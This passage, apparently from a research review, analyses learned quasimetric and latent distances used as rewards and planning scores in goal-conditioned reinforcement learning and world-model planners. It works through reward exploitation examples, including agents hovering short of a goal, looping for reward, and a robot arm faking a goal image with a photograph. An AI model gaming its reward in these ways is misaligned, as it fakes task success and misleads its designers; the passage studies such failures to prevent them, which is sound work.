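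The behaviour recorded from each state is the same in every row. Sampling A more often produces more negative pairs of A with C, which lengthen the step from B to C. At 0.105 per step, a one-step journey appears to take about 8 steps in the first row and 29 in the last.

An unconstrained critic would recover 0.799 in all three rows, but with a quasimetric, the distance from B to C depends on a sampling decision unrelated to the environment. If the data come from a single Markov policy that visits every state, an exact fit exists and the sampling frequencies don't matter.

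### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

An ambiguous reward is harmless if every candidate leads to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for rewards inferred from demonstrations or human comparisons. The data are sufficient if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result in use. Most of the data sources studied in the paper are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data were collected.

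By this test, the offset k(g) is harmless to an agent that pursues one goal and uses the distance as a value, because it adds the same number to every action's value. *Learning Temporal Distances* makes this point in Lemma 3.2, although the printed version omits a logarithm and maximises the distance instead of minimising it.

The offsets can change comparisons between goals, because each goal has its own. In the example used to introduce the successor distance, the negated critic puts B closer to A than C is (−0.228 against 0.115). Subtracting the self-scores reverses the order, with B at 0.329 and C at 0.263. An agent choosing the nearer of the two as a subgoal would therefore pick B before the correction and C after it.

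The offset can also matter for a single goal if the reward at every step is based on the distance. Suppose the reward is r = 3 − d. A contrastive critic used directly as a reward has this form when c(g) = 3, for example if the agent never leaves g and g makes up 5% of later states. The agent can either enter the goal or stay at d = 1 forever. The table gives the discounted total for each choice at γ = 0.99.

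| Reward per step | At the goal, the episode | Finishing | Hovering at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − d | ends | 3 | 200 |
| 3 − d | continues | 300 | 200 |
| −d | ends | 0 | −100 |
| −d | continues | 0 | −100 |

If the episode ends at the goal, finishing earns 3 once, while hovering near the goal earns 2 on every step, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. The agent therefore learns to stop just short of the goal. With r = −d, no step can earn more than zero, so the agent gains nothing by hovering. CMD-1 removes this problem by discarding c(g).

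The same constant is harmless when the episode continues because adding it is then a form of potential shaping, which never changes which policies are optimal. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, except that Skalse and colleagues require it to be zero wherever an episode ends. Adding 3 to every step is the same as setting Φ to −300 everywhere, which is allowed if the episode never ends but not if it ends at the goal.

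A reward for progress can meet this requirement. Setting Φ(s) = −d(s, g) adds d(s, g) − γd(s′, g) to each step, and the identity property makes the potential zero at the goal. If episodes can end only at the goal, adding this term to the task's original reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the episode also ends when the robot falls over, the potential must be zero in the fallen state too, but −d would be a large negative number. The added term would then penalise falls more than the original task does and could make the robot too cautious.

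Using a reward in a different environment requires data that identify it more precisely. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data determine only a Q-function in one environment, the expected reward in another can take any value wherever the two environments' transitions differ. Their proof requires a reward that depends on the next state. A learned distance can fail simply because it describes routes through the environment where the data were recorded. If someone closes a door, the old distance still satisfies every quasimetric axiom, but it leads the agent to the closed door.

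## In theory, does the triangle inequality limit how far a reward can be exploited?

An agent exploits a latent-distance reward when it scores well without getting closer to the intended goal. The triangle inequality limits how quickly such a reward can rise along recorded steps, but it doesn't make the distances correct. If one learned distance is too short, the inequality can make the distances from many other states too short as well. It also doesn't stop an agent from raising its reward by changing what its camera sees.

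### A limit on the progress of one step

For any step from s to s′, the triangle inequality gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, s′) + d(s′, g), and therefore

d(s, g) − d(s′, g) ≤ d(s, s′).

The left side is the step's apparent progress towards the goal. For every recorded step, QRL trains d(s, s′) to be no larger than the step's cost. If training succeeds, no recorded step's apparent progress can exceed its cost, whatever the goal.

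In a corridor of states numbered 1 to 100, where the goal is state 100 and each step moves the agent one state in either direction, state 30 is 70 steps from the goal. An unconstrained network might wrongly put state 30 at distance 2 while scoring its neighbours correctly. Stepping back from 31 to 30 would then look like 67 steps of progress. A quasimetric network that gives each recorded step a distance of at most 1 can't make this isolated error. If state 30 is at distance 2, state 31 can be at most at 3, state 32 at most at 4, and so on. The network would have to underestimate the distance to the goal along a long stretch of the corridor, and QRL's training objective, which spreads states apart, would counteract the error at every state in that stretch.

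A network without a quasimetric head can approach the same limit through a penalty. Durugkar and colleagues train a function f(s, g) to be high at the goal and low at the states the agent visits, and penalise it when it changes by more than 1 in one step. Rewards based on f sped up learning on three of four simulated robot-arm tasks. However, the penalty has to cover each combination of step and goal, while a quasimetric network needs only one limit on d(s, s′) to cover every goal. Their penalty also discourages sudden increases in distance, which are sometimes correct, for example when a robot falls off a ledge and may be 30 steps farther from its goal after one step.

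The limit is looser for contrastive distances, because the learned d(s, s′) can be greater than the one step it takes to get from s to s′. In the pooled recordings from A to B and from B to C, the best fit put C almost 14 steps from B, so the single real step between them counts as almost 14 steps of progress. Luck has a similar effect on the successor distance. At γ = 0.99, winning the earlier one-step gamble counts as about 70 steps of progress, although the failures balance this on average.

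The recorded data doesn't limit d(s, s′) for steps it doesn't contain. If the network puts two neighbouring states 40 steps apart, the triangle inequality allows a single step between them to count as 40 steps of progress. An agent that leaves the recorded part of the environment could find such steps and collect the reward for them.

### Why going in circles doesn't pay

An agent rewarded at each step for the decrease in its distance to the goal gains nothing by going round a loop, whether or not the distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose four states in a loop have distances 7, 2, 9 and 4. The steps of one lap earn 5, −7, 5 and −3, which add up to zero. The total is zero for any four numbers, including the outputs of an untrained network.

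An agent can gain reward by looping if the reward counts gains and ignores losses. Each lap in this example then gives a reward of 10. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away. The rider learned to ride in circles.

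Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to rewards that are not differences in a potential. They also proved the rule used earlier, that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the potential. With −d as the potential, the discounted total of the shaping terms after n steps is

d(s₀, g) − γⁿ d(sₙ, g),

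because all the distances in between cancel. The last term disappears if the agent reaches the goal, and shrinks to nothing if the agent carries on forever with bounded distances. Every policy therefore collects the same total, d(s₀, g), from the shaping term. A wrong distance can slow down learning, but the task's own reward still determines which policy is best.

This protection requires a task reward that is itself correct. If the shaping term were the agent's only reward, all policies would be equally good. Leaving out the γ also weakens the protection, since

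d(s, g) − d(s′, g) = [d(s, g) − γd(s′, g)] − (1 − γ)d(s′, g).

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping. The rest is a small penalty on every step for being far from the goal, so errors in d can change which policy is best.

Durugkar and colleagues suggest shaping as one use for their learned function, but their experiments use f(s′, g) minus a constant as the reward, which the theorem doesn't cover. The constant is the largest value of f for the goal, so the reward is never positive, which avoids the hovering problem described earlier. They suspected that hovering was why FAIRL, an imitation method with positive rewards near the target, failed on their tasks. When they rescaled its rewards to be always negative, it did about as well as their own method.

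### One false step in a corridor

Now suppose that the corridor's recordings contain one false step, a jump from state 20 to state 95 at a cost of 1. A faulty position sensor could produce such a record. The jump puts state 20 at distance 6 from the goal, one step for the jump and five for the rest of the way. From any other state, the agent can either walk directly to the goal or walk to 20 and "jump", and the ideal QRL distance is the shorter of the two:

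d(s, 100) = min(100 − s, |s − 20| + 6).

| State | True distance | Distance with the false jump | Where the agent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 25 | forwards, to state 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 6 | tries to jump |
| 21 | 79 | 7 | backwards |
| 50 | 50 | 36 | backwards |
| 56 | 44 | 42 | backwards |
| 57 | 43 | 43 | either way |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | forwards |

One false record misdirects an agent in every state from 21 to 56. If the agent starts anywhere below 57 and always moves to the neighbour with the smaller distance, it ends up at state 20. It can't make the jump, so it steps to 19 or 21 and back indefinitely.

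The limit on progress holds throughout. Walking backwards from state 56 to state 20 reduces the distance from 42 to 6, exactly one unit per step, so the rewards look normal. If only the value at state 20 were false, only an agent at state 21 would turn back. The triangle inequality removes the sudden jump in reward on the way to the error, but it also spreads the error's effect across 36 states.

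An agent that plans further ahead may also stay near state 20. If its reward after each step is −d, moving back and forth there earns a discounted total of about −650 at γ = 0.99. Walking to the real goal earns about −1,290, because the agent must first pass through states with larger distances. At γ = 0.999 the totals are about −6,500 and −1,760, so the agent walks to the goal. With potential shaping, the shaping term adds exactly 6 to the total for both behaviours, and the task's own reward is higher for walking to the goal at either discount.

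Real networks can produce false shortcuts even when the data contains no false record. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) use the term "wormhole" for two distant states that a network wrongly places close together. They train several networks on the same data and combine their distance estimates, since separately trained networks are less likely to make the same random error. This wouldn't remove the jump from 20 to 95, because every network would learn from the same false record.

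How much harm the record does depends on whether the method accounts for how often a step occurs. Under QRL's ideal objective, each recorded step only sets an upper limit on one distance, regardless of its frequency, so a thousand ordinary steps from 20 to 21 do not contradict the jump. The successor distance takes frequency into account, so if one visit to state 20 in 1,000 appears to lead to 95, that chance is equivalent to a guaranteed route of about 688 steps at γ = 0.99. The record therefore barely changes the distances in a corridor of 100 states.

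QRL's implementation falls between the two, because it can stretch a rare step. If the false jump were one record in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the network could stretch it to 26 steps, and only states 21 to 44 would still turn back. If the jump were one record in about 88,000, the network could stretch it to its true length of 75 steps, and the error would disappear. But the distances alone aren't enough to tell whether a rare short step is an error or a real shortcut.

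### Why optimistic errors survive

Path relaxation replaces each distance with the length of the shortest route through any waypoint. Myers and colleagues state in a lemma of their 2025 paper that this never increases a distance. The proof printed under that lemma belongs to a different lemma, but the result holds because the starting state s is itself a possible waypoint, and choosing it gives back the original distance.

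Taking the smallest of many noisy estimates favours the ones that are too low. Suppose 100 waypoints all lie on routes that take 50 steps, and the estimates for these routes have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 steps. Each estimate is right on average, but the smallest of the 100 averages about 37.5 steps.

Q-learning has the same weakness because it takes the largest estimated value over the possible actions. With three actions and errors of the same size, the chosen action would appear about 4 steps too close. Choosing among waypoints is riskier because there are far more of them than actions. But Q-learning repeats this choice for each step of the route, while joining two halves of a route at a time takes far fewer rounds. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) also criticizes both kinds of update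 because they can select overestimated values and pass their errors on.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) warns that the danger from optimistic waypoints may be catastrophic when the search covers every state. Its method considers only waypoints from the same recording as the start and the goal, and replaces the strict maximum with a softer one. It succeeded in 79% of attempts at a long task with a humanoid in a giant maze, and in 97% and 51% of attempts at two long button puzzles. Two earlier methods that chose waypoints from the whole state space never exceeded 2% on these tasks, and Transitive RL also did much worse with random waypoints. However, QRL, which doesn't search for waypoints, succeeded in at most 3% of attempts on the same tasks, so optimistic waypoints can't be the only obstacle there.

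Jeon and Lee avoid the choice for part of their training. They split each recorded segment at its midpoint and multiply the values of the two halves, which gives the length of the route the agent took. In a deterministic environment, that route is never shorter than the best one. But this method can't find a better route that combines several recordings, so they add a second loss that favours shorter routes and brings back some of the optimism. Removing either loss made the agent worse.

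A quasimetric network doesn't carry out path relaxation as a separate step. When a direct distance conflicts with the sum of its two legs, training can shorten the direct distance or lengthen a leg. The contrastive loss can raise or lower distances. In QRL, the recorded data can only lower distances, and only the term that spreads states apart can raise them.

The idealised version of TMD can't raise a state's distance. Action invariance and path relaxation only lower distances, and the one-step backup changes only distances that start from a state–action pair. So if a state's distance to the goal starts too low, it stays too low. This is why the convergence theorem assumes that no initial distance is below the optimal one. A neural network may not meet this condition at the start of training, although the contrastive loss in the practical version can correct some underestimates.

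Optimistic distance estimates do less harm when a planner combines them with real path lengths. Wang and colleagues point out that a quasimetric that preserves the lengths of single steps is an admissible heuristic, meaning it never overestimates the remaining distance. With such a heuristic, the search algorithm A* always finds the shortest path. It adds the real length of the path so far to the estimated length of the rest, so an estimate that is too low only makes it search longer. Given a correct map of the corridor and the false distances in the table, A* would still find the 50-step route from state 50. An agent that only reduces its estimated distance at each step doesn't take real path lengths into account.

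Wang and colleagues also suggest that agents should test short distances for which they have seen no short path. This could expose a wormhole caused by the network's own generalisation. Testing wouldn't remove the false jump, because a failed attempt at state 20 only records another ordinary step, and the false record keeps limiting the distance until somebody deletes it.

### Where recordings are missing

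QRL's objective has the opposite effect where the data have gaps. If no recording crosses from state 60 to state 61, nothing limits the distance from the first 60 states to the goal, and the objective makes it as large as possible. An agent that starts there gets little guidance, but it isn't drawn to a false shortcut. Giammarino and Qureshi prove that, under their assumptions, the distance learned with their slope constraint may also be too long, by a factor of at most 1 + ε, where ε is the permitted violation.

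This caution applies fully only if the network can freely move each pair of states apart. Real networks give similar vectors to similar observations, so the vectors for two places on opposite sides of a thin wall may stay close together. Training also pushes apart only states sampled from the data, and an agent can reach states outside that sample.

Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, address this by training a classifier to recognise states outside the data. They create its negative examples by mixing or extrapolating recorded states, assuming that most of the results are unreachable. Without the classifier, routes passed through "phantom" regions and their quasimetric underestimated travel times, even though its distances still obeyed the triangle inequality.

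### When the agent can change what it observes

A quasimetric head compares the vectors that an encoder produces. By the identity property, it assigns distance zero to any observation with the same vector as the goal, whatever the true state of the world.

Suppose a robot arm needs 60 steps to push a puck to a marked spot, and the goal is a camera image of the puck on that spot. The arm can also slide a photograph of the finished scene in front of the camera in 8 steps. If the photograph fills the view and looks the same as the real scene, the encoder produces the same vector for both. The distance is then zero, and the arm earns the full reward without touching the puck.

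Any reward calculated from the image alone has this problem, with or without a metric. The triangle inequality extends the problem to other states. Once the recordings include the trick with the photograph, the starting state can be at most 8 steps from the goal, and a state k steps before the starting state can be at most k + 8 steps from the goal. Each step towards the photograph counts as one step of progress, so it stays within the limit on progress per step.

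Unlike the jump in the corridor, this short route really exists. The recordings are accurate, so there is nothing to delete, and combining several networks won't help because their estimates would all be correct. The distance correctly measures how quickly the arm can make the camera produce the goal image. The designer's mistake was to treat that image as proof that the puck had moved.

The same thing can happen without any interference if the encoder leaves out something important. With the earlier encoder that doesn't record the puck, moving the empty gripper to the spot is enough. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* notes that the identity property and the triangle inequality hold for any encoder, so satisfying them isn't evidence that the encoder records the puck.

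Preventing this exploit requires inputs that distinguish the photograph from the finished task. With only the first camera, the two inputs are identical, so no training objective can separate them. A second camera that the arm can't reach or block makes the inputs different. QRL's objective then favors placing them far apart, because the arm still needs many steps to get from one to the other.

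## What happens when planners and agents optimise learned latent distances?

A planner that searches through a world model keeps whichever actions score best on a learned distance, including those that score well by mistake. Several studies from 2026 examine this in LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from camera images. Its encoder turns each image into a vector of 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates how actions will change that vector. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the vectors spread out, but does not use goals.

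To reach a goal image, the standard planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random action sequences, predicts where each one ends, and keeps the 30 whose final vectors are closest to the goal's by squared straight-line distance. It then draws 300 new sequences that resemble those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds, so one decision requires predicting 9,000 sequences.

### Reliable only near the goal

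The simplest test is TwoRoom, in which a camera looks down on an agent that moves between two rooms through a doorway. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) placed the agent at recorded positions and compared the latent distance between pairs of positions with the true distance.

| True distance (units) | Average latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
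| 20–40 | 18.5 | 0.18 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 | −0.03 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 | negative |

Latent distance for pairs less than 20 units apart already averages 77% of the largest value in the table, which leaves little room to distinguish pairs farther apart. Past about 120 units, latent distance falls by less than 4%, but even a slight reversal can send a planner the wrong way because it only compares scores. With goals 100 steps away, the planner failed in 37 of 50 attempts, and in 26 of those failures the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

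The encoder did record the agent's position, which a linear formula recovered from the vector with an average error of 1.7 units. When Singh scored sequences by the distance between these recovered positions, success rose from 26% to 88% with the same world model. The predictor wasn't the main problem either. Its error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner never used predictions more than 25 steps ahead.

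Singh also writes that, across four versions of the model, success on distant goals rises with the quality of the latent distance and falls with prediction accuracy. The figures fit the claim about latent distance but only partly fit the one about prediction accuracy. Of the three versions with a reported prediction error, the least accurate reached the most goals (80%), but the most accurate reached 26% and the middle one only 14%.

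*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* found the same pattern in a larger test. It sorted 900 start-goal pairs in TwoRoom into five equal groups by physical distance. LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 99.8% of attempts in the nearest group and 7.6% in the farthest.

The paper's explanation is that the vectors lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional space. Straight-line distance is accurate over short stretches of this surface, but over longer ones the line cuts across the bends. The proposed fix links training vectors that are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours and measures distance by the shortest path through these links. With this distance and the same world model, the success rate in the farthest group was 91%.

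Two checks support this explanation. The first measured straight lines between the same linked vectors, to test whether the gain came only from staying close to the training data. This method reached 41% of goals 75 steps away, compared with 95% for paths along the links. The second check replaced the predictor with the simulator, which made every prediction exact. Paths along the links then reached all 100 goals, while straight-line distance reached 19%, down from 24% with the predictor.

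The repair helped less when the agent had to move objects. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked pose, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. With goals 100 steps away, success rose from 13% to 28% in Push-T and from 35% to 51% in Cube. A gripper that almost touches a cube looks much like one that holds it, so the two states may be neighbours on the surface even though the arm can lift the cube in only one.

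Latent distance also flattens in Push-T. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.41 between latent and physical distance among the closest 5% of pairs of scenes, but only 0.11 among the rest.

### A perfect planner that never moves

A planner can fail in this way even when its predictions are perfect. In *Aim Short to Reach Far*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) construct an agent that travels along the curve of points (s, s²) towards a goal at s = 2. Each action raises s by any amount from 0 to 1/8. The planner looks five actions ahead, predicts their results exactly and always finds the sequence that ends closest to the goal.

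| Position s | Fewest actions left | Straight-line distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 28 | 3.91 |
| −1 | 24 | 4.24 |
| −0.5 | 20 | 4.51 |
| 0 | 16 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The curve dips before it climbs to the goal, so the agent must first move away from the goal. From any start between −1.5 and −1, every movement within five actions increases the straight-line distance to the goal, so staying still scores best. Staying still again scores best at the planner's next decision, so the agent never moves. Six waypoints along the curve solve the problem because the agent can reach each one within five actions.

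Liu and colleagues then tried waypoints with LeWorldModel. Their planner looks for a recording that starts with an image like the current one and later reaches something like the goal, then uses the frame five actions after the recording's start as the waypoint. With goals 100 to 150 actions away, average success over four tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of search towards a waypoint also worked better than 30 rounds towards the final goal.

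The failures resembled the construction. In Push-T, 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal as target ended with the agent hardly moving, while all 89 successes with waypoints included a stretch in which the physical error grew. However, the planner has an advantage it would lack in ordinary use, because it is given the number of actions the original recording took to get from the start to the goal, which a user setting a new goal wouldn't know.

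### What the axioms leave out

The straight-line distances on the curve satisfy every quasimetric axiom, including the triangle inequality. Squaring them violates the triangle inequality but doesn't change which of two end points is closer, so a planner that scores only the end point makes the same choice with both. Satisfying the triangle inequality therefore can't prevent the agent from stalling.

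It can't prevent the flattening in TwoRoom either, because LeWorldModel's latent distance behaves much like the earlier distance capped at 10 steps, which was still a valid quasimetric. The reversal can also happen with any straight-line distance, because a curved route can bend back towards the goal's vector before the agent nears the goal.

These distances are not calibrated to travel time. A distance equal to the number of actions left would fall steadily from 28 to 0 along the curve, and the planner would start moving at once. QRL's training provides this calibration by tying distance to the cost of each recorded step, but LeWorldModel's training does not.

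Even true physical distance can be a poor substitute for travel time. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) replaced the world model with an exact simulator and scored action sequences by the actual distances of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions. On 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, the planner, which looked five steps ahead, succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. A learned world model did about as well at 20 steps (40%), so better predictions would hardly have helped there.

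Looking farther ahead also reduces the problem, because if a planned sequence reaches the goal, the distance has to be accurate only at the end of the sequence. In tests of whole tasks with the learned model, Alrasheed and colleagues raised success from 30% to 47% by predicting as far as the goal. Subgoals from an expert's demonstration, placed five steps ahead, raised it to 76%.

Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions. This doesn't matter on the curve, where the agent never needs to go back, and it matters little in TwoRoom, where the trip back takes just as long. It should matter more in Push-T, where the agent can push the block into a corner but can't pull it out.

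### When a better score means a worse plan

If a score ranks some bad plans above good ones, a more thorough search is more likely to find those bad plans. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) gives an example from Push-T. An expert's actions had a latent cost of 4.75, and the planner found a sequence with a cost of 4.40. As the planner lowered the cost, the sequence moved away from the expert's actions, and its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest.

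A single trace can't show how common this is. Pham and Bera add a second check to each plan. A separate network estimates the physical state from the predicted vector, and the planner compares it with the goal's physical state. A plan scores well only if it is close to the goal on both measures. With goals 25 steps away, average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. This gain is for the whole planner, which also replaces random sampling with a gradient-based search and starts from a learned guess at the right actions.

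Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied how much a small network planned in Push-T. The network planned by repeatedly updating a sequence of actions. Chen ran 16 episodes up to the same decision, gave that decision 4, 8 or 12 updates, and gave every later decision 8. The agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 episodes respectively. The extra updates turned two successes into failures and no failures into successes.

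In two episodes, additional planning updates lowered the predicted cost but turned success into failure. In one, the cost fell from 19.7 after four updates to 10.3 after eight. In the other, it fell from 21.7 after eight updates to 7.5 after 12. Both episodes used the same starting scene, and success didn't change in the other seven scenes, so the experiment shows that more planning can hurt but not how often it does. Chen couldn't determine whether the cause was the predictor, the latent distance or a later decision.

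Some errors come entirely from the world model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, a learned planner found action sequences in which the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would stick to it. The predicted vector was close to the goal's, so even a perfect distance would have given the plan a good score. Retraining the world model on the planner's attempts, including its failures, raised success from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, another world model. Retraining also made the false grasps rarer but didn't eliminate them.

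The goal image is another weak point. Bhosikar and colleagues found that changes to the image too small for a person to notice could reduce success in Push-T from 87% to 32%.

### Distances trained on time

Singh trained a small network to estimate travel time as the number of steps between two frames of the same recording. This requires no extra labels because the order of the frames is known. The estimate is symmetric and is not constrained to satisfy the triangle inequality. When the planner used this estimate as its score, it reached 98% of the TwoRoom goals 100 steps away, compared with 88% using recovered positions and 26% using the original latent distance.

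Planning with the estimated time probably worked better than planning with recovered positions because the estimate reflects the wall between the rooms. Among pairs of positions the same distance apart, the estimated time was 24% higher when the pair lay on opposite sides of the wall. The distance between recovered positions ignores the wall, and the original latent distance was 4% lower across it. So the estimated time was better for planning, even though it predicted physical distance less accurately, because it came closer to travel time.

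The method did much worse on the released LeWorldModel weights. Planning with estimated time reached only 34% of the goals, while planning with recovered positions reached 70%. Singh's network was trained on vectors from real images, but a planner gives it predicted vectors, which were less accurate in the released model. The network's average error was 74% larger on predicted vectors than on real ones. Training on both kinds reduced that difference to 11%, and the 34% success rate was measured after this correction. A distance therefore needs to be accurate on predicted states as well as recorded ones.

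*Time-to-Goal* trains a distance that is symmetric and always obeys the triangle inequality. A small network transforms LeWorldModel's vectors, and the planner uses the straight-line distance between the transformed vectors. Training takes three frames from one recording and requires the second to be closer to the first than the third is, by a fixed margin. The network learns the order of events but not an exact number of steps.

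Average success over four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. The planner used straight-line distances between vectors both before and after the change, so the triangle inequality can't explain the improvement. The time-based training probably caused it, although in Cube the new planner also planned over a shorter horizon.

| Task | Original distance | *Time-to-Goal* |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18.0% | 58.7% |
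| Four rooms with distracting objects | 40.7% | 78.7% |
| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% |

These results come from scoring only the last one or two predicted states. A well-trained distance can still lead to bad behaviour if the planner uses it in the wrong objective. When the planner instead averaged the same distance over the whole predicted route, success in Cube dropped to 4.0%. An arm has to approach and grasp the cube before moving it, and the learned distance to the goal stays large during these steps. Averaging penalises these necessary steps, so a plan can score better by skipping them.

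### Distances that also depend on direction

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* uses an MRN head, so its distance depends on direction and always obeys the triangle inequality. Training uses one-step backups that favour the shorter travel times in the data. The paper gives the most direct comparison of this learned distance with the original latent distance, because it tests both with the same cross-entropy planner.

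| Task | World model | Latent distance | Learned quasimetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | PLDM | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| Cube, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Two-jointed arm, loose target | LeWorldModel | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Two-jointed arm, exact target | LeWorldModel | 80.3% | 63.3% |

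The learned quasimetric helped most on distant goals in LeWorldModel. The gain in Cube is larger than it looks, because an arm that does nothing already succeeds in 45% of those attempts. But the quasimetric made the planner worse at moving Reacher, a two-jointed arm, to a goal 25 steps away. Latent distance is usually accurate close to a goal, and the quasimetric may have lost some of that fine detail. The comparison changes both the training and the head, so it can't isolate the effect of direction or of the triangle inequality.

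The choice of search method also mattered. With the same learned distance, the paper's own planner, which learns how to improve a plan, reached 99.3% of the distant TwoRoom goals in LeWorldModel and 94.0% in PLDM. It needs nine predicted sequences per decision instead of 9,000.

In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also put an MRN head with the same two properties on LeWorldModel's vectors. They train it to match the recorded number of steps between frames up to eight steps apart, and use eight-step backups for frames further apart. On four tasks, the average error over one to eight steps was between 0.7 and 1.6 steps.

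Their agent learns its policy by advantage-weighted regression, with the learned distance setting the weights, and doesn't search when it acts. With goals 25 steps away, this raised success from 68% to 100% in Reacher, from 75% to 84% in Push-T and from 91% to 97% in Cube, compared with imitating all actions equally. The advantage-weighted policy also received the learned representation as an input, so the weighting may not account for the whole gain.

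Yuan and colleagues then removed the one-way part of the head from their full system and tested it on goals 25 steps away. Success changed from 90.7% to 90.0% in Push-T and from 96.0% to 98.7% in Cube, and stayed at 100% in TwoRoom and Reacher. These changes are smaller than the variation between evaluation runs, so direction had no measurable effect on success. This is surprising for Push-T, where the learned distance back from the goal was longer than the distance to it for 93% of the tested pairs. Irreversible mistakes may matter more on longer journeys, which this test did not cover.

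The full system also guards against some of the errors in the distance that a search can find. During training, the policy proposes actions, and the system uses the distance to score their predicted results. It first discards proposals that differ too much from recorded behaviour, or for which four separate predictors give conflicting results. Removing the comparison with recorded behaviour lowered success by 2.7 points in Push-T and 0.7 in Cube, and had no effect on the other two tasks.

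On six further tasks, the system's advantage over LeWorldModel's planner was larger for distant goals than for nearby ones. Its average success rate was 45.9% at 25 steps, compared with 43.2% for the planner, and 18.9% at 100 steps, compared with 10.7%. It still missed about four out of five distant goals, so a distance that is accurate over eight steps doesn't guarantee that the system will reach goals at 100 steps.

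Projective Quasimetric Planning (ProQ), by Kobanda and colleagues, combines QRL's training objective with an IQE head, so its distance is also a directed quasimetric. To build a map, ProQ scatters key points through the latent space and makes them repel one another like electric charges, so that they spread out evenly. It also uses the detector of unfamiliar states described earlier to keep the points within the region that the recordings cover.

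To reach a distant goal, the agent finds a short route through the key points and heads for the next one. Under an exact quasimetric, a detour is never shorter than the direct journey, so the map of key points is useful only if the planner excludes long direct hops. The policy then has to reach only nearby points. Kobanda and colleagues report that this guides agents to distant goals in a range of navigation tasks.

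### Comparing distances as search increases

If metric structure makes a distance harder to exploit, a quasimetric should remain more reliable than other distances as the planner searches more. None of the studies discussed here tests this by comparing quasimetric and other heads over a range of search budgets. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* compares a quasimetric with latent distance, but gives each standard planner a fixed budget taken from earlier work. Chen varies the amount of planning but uses only one distance.

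The study of distances along the latent manifold varied the number of action sequences the planner searched, from a fifth of the usual number to four times as many. With straight-line distance, quadrupling the number raised the success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any task, and more search didn't make the planner much worse. The alternative distance in that study was symmetric.

A direct test would be to train several distance heads on the same recordings with the same objective, attach each to the same world model, and then increase the amount of search while recording the learned distance and the true number of steps left. If the learned distance kept falling while the true number stopped falling or rose, the planner would be exploiting an error. Repeating the test with an exact simulator in place of the world model would separate errors in the distance from errors in the model's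 predictions.
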